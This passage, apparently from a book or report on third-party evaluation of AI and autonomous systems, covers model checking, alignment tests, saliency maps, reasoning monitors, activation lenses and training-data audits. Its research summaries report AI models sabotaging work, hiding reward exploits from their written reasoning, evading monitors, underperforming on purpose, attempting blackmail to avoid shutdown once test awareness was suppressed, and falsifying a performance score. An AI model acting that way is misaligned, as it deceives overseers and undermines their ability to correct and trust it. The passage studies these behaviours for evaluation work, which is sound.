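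The operator is usually the only party that has these figures. Lin and colleagues give the example of Waymo's own safety analysis, in which Kusano and colleagues compared the crashes in 7.14 million miles of driving without a human driver against benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison relied on the company's mileage, so the public crash databases could not have supported it. The company also has an interest in the result, but Lin and colleagues do not reject such studies for that reason. They ask for openness about definitions, benchmarks and access to data, and for independent replication where feasible.

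A regulator could require mileage and encounter counts, broken down by place, time and road type. It would need this breakdown to compare robotaxis fairly with human drivers on similar roads in similar conditions. Robotaxis that mostly drive on slow city streets in good weather would probably have a different crash rate from the national average, however good their software is.

Even with complete exposure data, questions about very rare events take a long time to settle. If an outcome occurs once in 100 million miles, the rule of three requires a fleet to drive 300 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA attributed to Waymo in 2025, that would take almost three years. By the same rule, if a particular kind of crash never occurred in 7.14 million miles, the upper bound on its rate would be about one in 2.4 million miles. That bound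 may be informative about minor collisions, but it is of little use for estimating the risk of death.

### Searching for violations

Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare faults. In an adversarial search, the evaluator uses the result of each test to choose the next, focusing on conditions where the system seems weakest. If a robotaxi hesitates when a pedestrian carries an umbrella, the next test might add rain and a second umbrella.

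Souly and colleagues automated such a search for their sabotage study. A second language model played the user and supplied the results of the tools the tested model tried to use. When the tested model refused a task or produced a comment that it seemed to be in an evaluation, the second model could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.

A single confirmed violation shows that the system does not conform, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The rule of three does not apply because the evaluator did not draw the tests at random, so 3,000 failed attempts to find a violation give no bound on the rate of violations in ordinary use. They may be much better evidence than 3,000 random trials if the evaluator is skilled, and worse if the evaluator keeps returning to the same idea. The evaluator can test the search by planting a known fault in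 a copy of the system and checking whether the search finds it, though a natural fault may be harder to detect.

The search can also distort its own results. Because the second model went back whenever the first mentioned a test, the final version of a conversation might contain no such remark even if several abandoned versions did. Souly and colleagues therefore counted these remarks in three ways: in the final version, in any version, and as an average over all versions. They also found that the second model, which was told to look for misconduct, sometimes made harmless tasks objectionable. It turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training models to do pupils' homework for them, which the model under test sometimes refused. The researchers removed the instruction for some of the tests.

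They caution that a model inclined to sabotage might attempt it only when confident of not being caught, or might wait for a trigger that the search never produced.

### Checking every case on a list

An evaluator can rule out violations if there are few enough possible situations to test them all. Suppose the shop's payment server receives three inputs: a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $100, whether there is a valid receipt, and whether the customer made a threat. That makes 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 combinations, and a computer can quickly confirm that the threat never changes the decision. The result covers every input the server can receive, but not the language model that reads the email and decides whether there was a valid receipt.

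Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an exhaustive check of this kind on a robot that shares a space with a person and some dangerous objects. When the person seems about to walk into danger, planning software suggests points where the robot could intercept them, and a separate module chooses one. The researchers gave the module Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a trial code of ethics. In order of priority, the robot must keep people from harm, obey orders and protect itself.

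For any two suggestions, each law can favour the first, favour the second or be neutral. Three laws therefore give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations for two suggestions, and up to 27³ = 19,683 for three suggestions, which form three pairs. The researchers used a computer to check every combination and confirmed that the module chose an action that endangered the robot only when every alternative violated a higher law. They checked only sets of two or three suggestions, so the result does not extend to four. Dennis and Fisher also point out that the result does not settle whether anybody would want Asimov's laws in a real robot.

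### Proving what a decision module will choose

Real decisions come in sequences, and what a system does now can depend on what it has already tried. Model checking deals with this by examining every sequence of events allowed by a finite description of the system and its surroundings. If none of them violates the norm, the evaluator has proved conformity for that description.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies model checking to the ethics of an unmanned aircraft. Ordinary control software flies the aircraft, and a higher layer, a program called a rational agent, makes the main decisions. The agent has explicit goals, beliefs about the world, and intentions, which are the plans it is currently carrying out. A computer can examine these because a programmer wrote them out.

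In normal flight the agent follows plans that somebody has already checked. When these run out, a planner proposes new ones and lists the ethical principles that each would violate. The agent then applies an ethical policy, which ranks the principles by how serious it is to break them, with higher numbers for more serious violations. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier version of the work by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, gives an example in which the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe place to land.

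| Plan | Principles violated, with rank |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with overhead power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), rule against low flying (2), damage to own aircraft (1) |
| Land in a field with people | Hitting people (5), rule against low flying (2) |
| Land on an empty public road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), rule against low flying (2) |

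The agent compares the plans by their worst violations and moves down the ranks if they tie. It rejects the field with people because landing there involves a 5. The other two plans tie at 4, but landing near the power lines also involves a 3, so the agent chooses the road.

The researchers wanted to prove that the agent never does something unethical while a better option is available. In another scenario from the earlier version, a second aircraft flies straight at the unmanned one and may appear or disappear at any moment. Hitting an object on the ground is principle φ₃, and hitting an aircraft is the more serious φ₄. One of the four properties that the researchers proved is

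□ (B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate(φ₃, φ₄))

The box means "always" and B means "the agent believes". The formula means that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried risks hitting something on the ground or colliding with an aircraft. The model checker examined 54 states for each property and took 21 to 25 seconds.

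The 2016 version added a check that the policy leads to sensible choices. According to Dennis and Fisher, the emergency landing scenario now included an empty field, and the researchers checked every combination of available landing sites. They confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft would land on a road only when no empty field was available. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that verifying four properties of this version took four days. The two versions differ too much to estimate how quickly verification time grows, but four days for one small agent suggests that verifying an aircraft with hundreds of possible plans would be a serious computing problem.

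The model checker in this work examines the agent's actual code, which avoids much of the risk of proving something about a description that isn't true of the real program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends this model checker for that reason, and suggests translating the proved properties into ordinary language so that people without mathematical training can compare them with what they want. An outside evaluator needs the source code to repeat the proof.

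### Why the proof stops at perception

Every property in the proof concerns what the agent believes. The 2016 paper claims that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If a camera network reports an empty field where there are people, the agent will choose the field, and all the proved properties will still hold. They will also hold if the planner fails to list a principle that a plan would violate. In the earlier version, the researchers wrote simple stand-in planners for each scenario.

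Model checking is hard to extend to the camera network. No programmer wrote down what counts as a person in an image, so there is no explicit statement to compare the network with, and there are too many possible images to check one by one. In Tempe, even a perfect decision module would have had no reason to brake while Uber's software predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's lane.

An evaluator can still combine the proof with a sample. Suppose the camera network detects the people in all of 3,000 randomly chosen test images of occupied fields. By the rule of three, it overlooks them at most once in 1,000 such fields, with 95 per cent confidence. If the decision module is proved correct and the planner is reliable, the same limit applies to how often the aircraft mistakes an occupied field for an empty one and lands there. The combined claim can be no stronger than the sample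 allows. But the proof is useful to an accident investigator, who can look for the cause in the module's inputs or in the policy itself.

The exclusions extend beyond perception to the aircraft's normal operation. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the design assumes this operation is ethical because somebody has tested or verified it separately. The method is also of little use for the refund agent, because the language model makes most decisions and there is no ranking of principles to inspect. A shop could put an explicit module between the model and the payment server, and an evaluator could then prove what that module permits.

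A correct proof can also start from the wrong values. Dennis and Fisher give an example from their own work, a smart home that had to deal with a fire at night. They programmed it with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. They gave the safety of the people in the house a value of +10, and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People needed the lights to see their way out, so using electricity counted as a bad means to a good end, and the system would not evacuate them.

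Each number looks reasonable, and residents shown the list might well have approved it. Dennis and Fisher conclude that approval by the people affected is not enough, and that evaluators should also check concrete scenarios with an agreed right answer, for example that the system always evacuates the house when there is a fire. The researchers who built the system at first disagreed about how to repair it.

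### Testing whether a system shares a person's values

Model checking needs a written policy. A system that learned its priorities from data has no such policy, but it might still be possible to test whether those priorities match a person's. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driving test, with a short set of questions that any system would have to pass.

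They represent a person's values by a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world. The value of a state is the total reward a system can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Let V*(s) be the highest value attainable from state *s*, and V^π(s) the value that the system's actual policy π achieves, both measured by the person's reward function. The system is ε-aligned if

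V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

In every state, then, the system's way of acting loses at most ε of what the person could have had. Exact alignment means that ε is zero. The definition is demanding because a single state with a loss above ε fails the system, however rarely that state occurs.

An invented example shows how the test works. Residents care about two features, how long pedestrians wait and how long passengers wait, and they mind each second of pedestrian waiting three times as much as each second of passenger waiting. The reward is therefore −3 for each second a pedestrian waits and −1 for each second a passenger waits.

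| Situation | Action | Pedestrian waits | Passenger waits | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the kerb | Give way | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | Go first | 4 | 0 | −12 |
| Pedestrian still approaching | Give way | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Pedestrian still approaching | Go first | 1 | 0 | −3 |

The residents want the car to give way to the pedestrian at the kerb and go first when the pedestrian is still approaching. Now suppose the car's own reward function is −a for each second a pedestrian waits and −b for each second a passenger waits. The evaluator takes the waiting times for the better action in each situation, subtracts those for the worse one, and multiplies by the car's weights. Both results must be positive:

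At the kerb: (0 − 4) × (−a) + (5 − 0) × (−b) = 4a − 5b > 0

Still approaching: (1 − 0) × (−a) + (0 − 6) × (−b) = 6b − a > 0

Every possible pair of weights can be plotted as a point on a plane. Each inequality then selects the points on one side of a line, a region called a half-space, and the car passes if its weights are in both half-spaces. Here, the weight it gives a pedestrian's second must be more than 1.25 times and less than 6 times the weight it gives a passenger's. The car does not have to use the residents' ratio of 3, because any ratio in that range leads to the same choices.

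| Car's weights | 4a − 5b | 6b − a | Result | Largest loss to residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 1 | 3 | 4 | Passes | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | −1 | 5 | Goes first at the kerb | 7 |
| a = 8, b = 1 | 27 | −2 | Gives way needlessly | 3 |

Only the first car is exactly aligned. If the regulator tolerates an ε of 3, the over-cautious car is also acceptable, but the pushy one is not. In a longer task, the evaluator would use the expected total waiting times over the rest of the journey, and each state would give one inequality for every pairing of a best action with a worse one. Many of these inequalities are redundant, so the final test can be short.

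Brown and colleagues prove that an evaluator can verify a system's alignment without seeing the weights, by asking which of two courses of action the system prefers. Two such questions were enough in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. In a driving simulator with artificial human preferences, the best tests classified every system correctly, and one of them needed six questions. A pilot study using preferences from real people reached 72 per cent accuracy. Exact verification is impossible if the evaluator can only observe actions, because the system might act differently the next time it is in the same state.

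These guarantees rest on assumptions that large learned models may not satisfy. The main one is that the system is rational, meaning that it always acts to maximise some reward function. The evaluator relies on this to infer the system's behaviour in new situations from a few answers. If a slight change in the wording of an email changes which customer the refund agent favours, there may be no set of reward weights that describes the agent, and its answers to six questions would reveal little about its answer to a seventh. The answers must also be honest, but the model may recognise that a question about its preferences is a test.

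The reward must also be a weighted sum of features that the person and the system share, which Brown and colleagues consider their biggest assumption. They argue that the features can be as complex as needed, including quantities learned by a neural network, and that an approximate match may be good enough. This answers the worry that a weighted sum is too simple, but it helps less if residents care about being startled by a silent car and nothing in the car's network corresponds to that. For such cases, Brown and colleagues cite methods by which a robot can detect that it lacks a feature and ask for it.

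Finally, the test requires a single reward function, and a city may not have one. No set of weights can reproduce a circular majority like the one among parents, passengers and bus operators. Tzeng and Dignum add that values change, so a system aligned with a fixed objective may not stay aligned. If residents began to care seven times as much about a pedestrian's wait as about a passenger's, the car with weights of 2 and 1 would no longer be exactly aligned, even with unchanged software.

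## Learned components that cannot be read

An evaluator can directly read the ranking of ethical principles in Dennis and Fisher's aircraft, but nobody can yet read the norms of a large learned component from its weights. An evaluator who has the weights therefore still needs to test the model. Researchers have built tools that each give a partial view of such components, and an evaluator who uses one has to know how it can fail.

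### Why the weights do not show the norms

Suppose the refund agent has learned in training to ignore threats. The habit exists only as a pattern spread over billions of weights, which also produce everything else the agent does. The main obstacle to reading it is that no single weight stands for threats or for refunds. Seth and Sankarapu point to research on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The number of weights is a lesser obstacle, since a computer can go through 70 billion of them quickly.

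The evaluator also has nothing to compare the weights with. Training adjusts a model until its outputs on many examples score well, but no one writes down the rule it should learn. One refund agent might learn to decide by judging the receipt, and another to do the same unless the customer mentions a lawyer. If no customer in the training examples mentioned a lawyer, both would score equally well.

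Developers have much the same difficulty reading learned components. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has full access to it, but its researchers still had to invent a tool to find out which concepts the model uses as it works. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe the tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and report that they cannot interpret some of its readings.

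### Opacity and secrecy

A component is secret if someone could explain it but won't, and opaque if nobody can explain it. Neither property implies the other.

| | People can read it | Nobody can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Waymo's ranking of duties at a school bus, before the recall | The weights of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| Disclosed | A spending cap that the shop has published | The weights of Llama 3.3 70B |

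Disclosure removes secrecy, but it does not make learned components readable. Waymo's recall report showed outsiders how the software had ranked waiting relative to clearing the way. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but evaluators find them as hard to read as the developer does. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) accordingly lists third-party access to models and verification of their properties as separate problems.

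Disclosure can help an evaluator even when nobody can read the model itself, though a developer may argue otherwise. Much of what surrounds an opaque model is readable, including its instructions, its reward function and the results of the developer's own tests. Some of the instruments below also require the model's weights, so an evaluator without them has to deal with both the model's opacity and a lack of access to it.

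### Explaining one decision after the fact

The oldest of these instruments, the saliency map, explains a single decision. For a robotaxi's pedestrian detector, the map is a copy of the camera image that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the detector's result. Making one requires the image, the result and, for the common methods, the network itself, and involves calculating how much the result would change if each pixel changed slightly. An investigator could use one to ask whether the detector had reacted to a cyclist or to the hedge behind her.

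Some of these maps hardly depend on the network they are supposed to explain, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change greatly. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, still produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers were randomised. In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Some methods gave maps similar to those for a network trained on the true labels.

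The likely reason is that these methods partly trace edges, which come from the image rather than the network. The map of a street scene would highlight the cyclist's outline, and an investigator would naturally conclude that the detector had seen her. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed both checks. An evaluator can repeat the first check with little effort on the system under assessment, by scrambling a copy of the network and discarding any method whose maps stay the same. Passing this check shows only that a method's maps depend on the network, which is a minimal requirement.

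Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to correctly interpret a high-risk system's output. Seth and Sankarapu object that the article sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be, so under a permissive reading a developer could comply by providing saliency maps.

Even an accurate map would reveal little about norms. It might show that the cyclist's pixels influenced the detector, but the decision to leave her too little room came later, in the planning software. Evaluators can often learn more about norms by changing one part of the input and running the system again. If the refund agent paid a customer who made a threat, the evaluator can delete the threat from the email and see whether the agent still pays. This requires only black-box access to the same version of the system and enough repeated runs to average out the randomness in a language model's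 replies. The result explains only that decision, because the agent's response to another email may depend on something else.

### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. An evaluator can give the model a task and then read this text, or have another model search it, for signs of misconduct.

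The reasoning a model writes before it answers is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model uses that reasoning to work out its answer. A network can perform only a limited number of calculation steps before it produces its next word, so on a long problem it does better if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. An evaluator can read them too. The written reasoning is least informative when the model does not need it, and a model can decide whether to favour a customer who makes threats without a long calculation.

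A model's written reasoning is known to omit things that influenced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Two models answered multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. In another experiment, models trained on tasks with flaws that rewarded wrong answers learned to exploit those flaws on more than 99 per cent of prompts. In five of the six tasks, their reasoning mentioned the exploit on less than 2 per cent of prompts.

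If the refund agent disclosed the influence of threats 25 per cent of the time, as Claude did with hints in exam questions, an evaluator who read its reasoning in three decisions influenced by threats would have a 42 per cent chance (0.75³) of finding no mention of a threat. For ten such decisions, the chance would be about 6 per cent. Both models are now old, and the rate for hints may not apply to refunds.

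More recent evidence suggests that monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less effective. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalled when GPT-6 Astra came out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card calls the overall decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

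However, OpenAI says the evasion came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. An outside evaluator would want to know whether the monitor that produced those flags relied partly on the model's written reasoning. If it did, a model that writes fewer incriminating things would draw fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

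Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that something influenced a decision than that it did not. If the refund agent writes that it will pay a customer because he threatened to post a bad review, that is strong evidence that the threat influenced it, and the evaluator can confirm this by checking whether the agent still pays when the threat is removed. Reasoning that never mentions threats is only weak evidence that they had no influence. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

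### Reading internal representations

The third kind of instrument searches the model's activations for concepts, including ones the model does not write down. Gurnee and colleagues introduced one such instrument, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. It takes the activations at one layer and one point in the text and returns a list of words, ranked by how strongly those activations dispose the model to say them, now or later.

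To build the lens, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in a layer's activations would shift the model's final state, from which it picks its words. They average this effect over a thousand varied texts, which removes what is peculiar to any one of them. The result is one matrix *J* for each layer. With *h* for the activations and *W* for the model's own table that converts a final state into a score for every word,

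scores = W × norm(J × h)

where "norm" is a standard rescaling step. In a toy model, *h* might be the pair (2, 1), and *J* might turn it into (2, 3). If *W* scores "receipt" by the first number and "threat" by the second, and the rescaling leaves the order alone, "threat" comes out on top. The evaluator learns that the concept is active even if the model's reply never mentions it.

A word on the list could be a by-product that has no influence on the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tested this by swapping concepts. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared on the list, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. An evaluator with white-box access can run the same test on a suspicious word, which is not possible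 with a saliency map.

The experiment most relevant to evaluators involved a model that recognised a test. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and discovers that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. Using the rule of three, an evaluator would have reported an upper bound of 1.7 per cent on the rate of blackmail. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the patterns for these and similar words. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its reasoning fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 per cent. In most of the other runs, it still refused on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

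The reliability of this result is open to dispute. Anthropic invited outside reviews, which appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds the lens readings in this scenario persuasive. He finds the suppression less persuasive, because suppressing a pattern also makes the model less likely to say the corresponding word, and a model that never writes "this is a test" may act differently for that reason alone. He still expects that some of the effect is real. A regulator faces a further difficulty, because the 7 per cent figure comes from an altered model that nobody deploys.

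Nanda reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens built from only 25 short texts, so cost should not deter an outside evaluator. He considers the lens better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them, and expects many false positives. An accident investigator could use it to suggest what to look for. During Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false figures. That gives an investigator reason to look for deliberate falsification before assuming a misunderstanding, though it does not prove that the falsification was deliberate.

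The limits that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge would matter in almost any assessment:

- The lens can name only concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate words.
- It shows which concepts are active and not how they relate. If "threat" and "pay" both appear while the refund agent reads an email, the agent may be about to give in, or may have noted that it must not.
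- In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise.
- Well-practised behaviour can bypass the representations that the lens reads. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which language Claude named, but it went on writing fluent Spanish.

The last of these is the most serious for value alignment. A refund agent that has favoured threatening customers thousands of times in training may do so automatically, without any sign of it appearing on the list. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient. The lens is also of no use on networks without a vocabulary, such as a pedestrian detector. For these, an evaluator can train a probe, a small classifier that detects one chosen concept in the network's activations. A probe can detect only a concept that somebody thought to look for, and the network may not use the information the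 probe finds.

### Calibration on planted faults

Before relying on a reading, an evaluator needs to know how often the instrument detects real faults and how often it reports faults that do not exist. Natural faults are poor test cases because nobody knows for certain which models have them. Researchers therefore plant a fault in one copy of a model, keep another copy without the planted fault, and apply the instrument to both.

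Gurnee and colleagues did this with two models. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks, first from synthetic documents about cheating and then from practice. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" near the top of the list at the start of each reply. Many such words appeared, even on requests that offered no opportunity to cheat, while a clean version of the model showed almost none. The signal appeared after training on the documents alone, grew with practice, and weakened but did not vanish after safety training. Its strength also depended on where the researchers looked, and was greatest when they forced the reply to begin with "I". Prompts unrelated to coding produced no signal.

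The other was the model with a planted objective that human teams had investigated in the auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for every type of prompt, including a request to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared there for the clean version of the model. Neither word appeared with an older lens that reads the activations without the correction *J*.

Two successes out of two are only weak evidence of a high detection rate. An instrument that detects a share *d* of planted faults finds two out of two with probability *d* × *d*, which is 5 per cent when *d* is 0.22. The result is therefore compatible with a detection rate as low as 22 per cent. Finding fourteen out of fourteen would raise that lower limit to 81 per cent.

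The main doubt is whether planted faults resemble natural ones, and testing more models with planted faults cannot remove it. Nanda suspects that the training used to plant a fault disturbs a model's internals, for instance by making the model represent the planted subject all the time. That would explain why "reward" appeared during a multiplication. A tendency that arose gradually among many others might leave no such trace. The cheating model had also learned partly from synthetic documents, and the AuditBench study found behaviours planted that way easier to detect than those learned from demonstrations. The researchers knew which words to count, whereas an evaluator with no prior suspicion would have had to notice "reward" among words like "assistant" and "chat".

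Calibration is still worth requiring because it can disqualify an instrument. If an instrument misses planted faults, there is little reason to trust it to find subtler ones. An evaluator can make the exercise more realistic by having someone else plant the faults, using several methods, and by including models without planted faults. The report should then give the detection and false alarm rates separately for each planting method, and describe them as rates for planted faults.

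### Whether to require components that people can read

If none of these instruments can establish what a learned component's norms are, a regulator might refuse to license opaque components for high-stakes decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for something close to this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation of an opaque model is a second model, which must sometimes be wrong because it could otherwise replace the first, and that a readable model needs no such explanation. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as well as a proprietary risk score that American courts use.

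Explicit representations of a system's norms are even more appealing for third-party evaluation. In 2019, IEEE adopted the principle that the basis of a particular decision should always be discoverable, and noted that explicit representations make mathematical proof possible. If a robotaxi's norms were explicit, residents could see that it ranks a pedestrian's wait above a passenger's, and object if they disagreed.

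The case for accepting opaque components starts with tasks that have no good readable solution. Rudin's strongest evidence for readable models comes from data in which every entry means something, such as a person's age. A camera image consists of millions of brightness values, and no one has written rules that find pedestrians in it as reliably as a trained network does. The same is true of understanding a customer's email. Requiring readable software where it performs worse harms people. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year, roughly what Waymo's cars were covering in 2025. If it had one crash per million miles with a learned planner and 1.2 with a readable one (both rates are invented), the readable planner would result in 20 more crashes a year. A regulator that required it would have to justify those crashes to the people who were hurt.

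Defenders of opaque components can also point out that regulators approve some medicines on the basis of trials, before anyone fully understands how they work. This comparison supports using strong outside evidence, including random samples from real use and monitoring after approval. But it is limited because a learned component, unlike a drug, may change every few weeks and may detect that it is being tested.

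Readable software can also embody bad norms. Uber's one-second braking delay and Waymo's rule about clearing the way for buses were deliberate design choices that anyone with the right documents could have understood, and both caused harm or came close to it. But investigators could identify the fault in each case, and Waymo could correct its ranking directly, whereas the developer of a learned planner can only retrain it and test again.

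The two positions are closer for a whole system than for a single component. IEEE proposed adding a fail-safe component that monitors an opaque system and shuts it down or restricts its actions when it is about to break one of a few strict rules. This component must be understandable and extremely reliable, and it must not adjust itself while running. The shop's payment server, with its cap on refunds, works this way. Such a component reduces performance somewhat because it will sometimes stop a harmless action. Shutting down can also create a new danger, for example when a car is in traffic.

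It also depends on its inputs, which in Austin on 12 January included the remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus. A regulator can reasonably require a readable component wherever the system can measure the relevant facts without a learned one, such as the size of a refund, the speed of a car or the time of day. Where a norm depends on recognising a person or understanding a sentence, requiring a readable rule would mostly shift the unreadable part to the rule's inputs. The regulator then has to rely on outside evidence, and should demand more of it as the possible harm grows.

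For language models, the dispute now extends to how developers build them. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) describes the design as more efficient, but the safety experts it interviewed worried that competitors would copy the technique and take it further, until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. This worried them more than Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. Such a standard would need a measured threshold to be useful to outside evaluators, such as the share of deliberately introduced influences that a model's written reasoning must mention. It would also need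 to cover every major developer, because a developer that alone kept its models readable would be at an efficiency disadvantage.

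## Training data that evaluators cannot see

When nobody can interpret a learned component, an evaluator can still examine its training data. The data may show which people rarely appear in it, which conduct the developer rewarded, and whether the component was trained on the evaluator's test. In 2016, IEEE listed closed data sets among the obstacles to outside assessment. Most are still closed, but researchers have developed several partial substitutes for access.

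### What the data can reveal

Suppose a robotaxi's pedestrian detector learned from 200,000 labelled pedestrians, of whom 100 used wheelchairs. In the city where the car will drive, one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, so a representative set would have contained 1,000. The detector misses 1 per cent of people on foot and 20 per cent of people in wheelchairs. (All these numbers are invented.)

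An evaluator who tests the detector on 1,000 pedestrians chosen at random from the city's streets will include about five wheelchair users. The detector has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of finding all five, so about a third of such tests will not reveal the problem. In the others, one or two missed wheelchair users are easy to overlook among the ten or so people on foot whom the detector also misses. The overall miss rate is 1.1 per cent, barely above the 1 per cent expected if the detector worked equally well for both groups.

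An evaluator who had counted the labels in the training data would have known to test the detector on wheelchair users. In a staged test with 100 wheelchair users, the detector would miss about 20, and even with only 14, the chance of at least one miss is above 95 per cent. The count alone does not prove a fault, because a detector may work well on people who rarely appear in its training data.

A test can also be invalid if it reuses images from the training data. Suppose 600 of an evaluator's 1,000 test images were in the training set. A pedestrian detector might find the pedestrian in all 600 of those, but in only 90 per cent of the 400 new images. It would score 96 per cent overall, although it misses one person in ten on streets it has not seen. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) gives this kind of contamination as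 a reason for auditing training data, alongside privacy and copyright.

### Reward rules as training data

A set of labelled images is fixed, so a developer could copy it and give it to an evaluator. In reinforcement learning, however, the model produces much of its own training material by attempting tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high reward. The developer chooses the tasks, the rule that computes the reward and, if people score the attempts, the raters and their instructions. An evaluator interested in norms needs information about these choices more than a copy of every attempt.

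Suppose the refund agent practises on simulated customers who each have a valid claim for $50. It earns 1 point if the customer does not write again, and loses 0.01 points for every dollar it refunds. Customers who get the refund never write again. When the agent stalls, 70 per cent of polite customers stop writing, but only 20 per cent of those who make threats stop.

| Customer | Average reward for paying | Average reward for stalling |
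|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Makes threats | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Training on this rule pushes the agent to pay customers who make threats and to stall polite ones, though the rule mentions neither group. An evaluator could predict this before sending any test emails, but would need to know both how the simulated customers behave and how the rule scores them.

Human ratings need a similar check. If raters prefer reassuring replies, for instance, they may reward the agent for promising a refund that nobody has approved. An evaluator could look for this by reading the raters' instructions and a random sample of the replies they compared.

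Some developers publish much of this. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its open language model OLMo 2 1B, and Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last stages of its training in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through two stages of reinforcement learning, one on mathematics and instruction-following and one on mathematics alone. An outsider who wanted to know how the model learned to be polite would therefore start with the example answers and the pairs.

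### Why the data stay out of reach

Developers and their customers withhold data for several unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Reason | Obstacle | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy | A competitor could copy the developer's selection of data | Inspection on the developer's premises, under a duty of confidentiality |
| Copyright | The developer may have no right to pass on copies of books or photographs | Inspection in place, or a list of works that the evaluator can obtain elsewhere |
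| Personal data | The refund agent's training emails contain names and addresses | Redaction, or counts that do not expose individual records |
| Size | Nobody can read trillions of words | Random samples and computer searches |
| Suppliers | The shop never had the data behind the language model it rents | A request to the supplier |
| Missing records | Nobody noted which data or reward rule went into which version | A duty to keep records from now on; the past may be unrecoverable |

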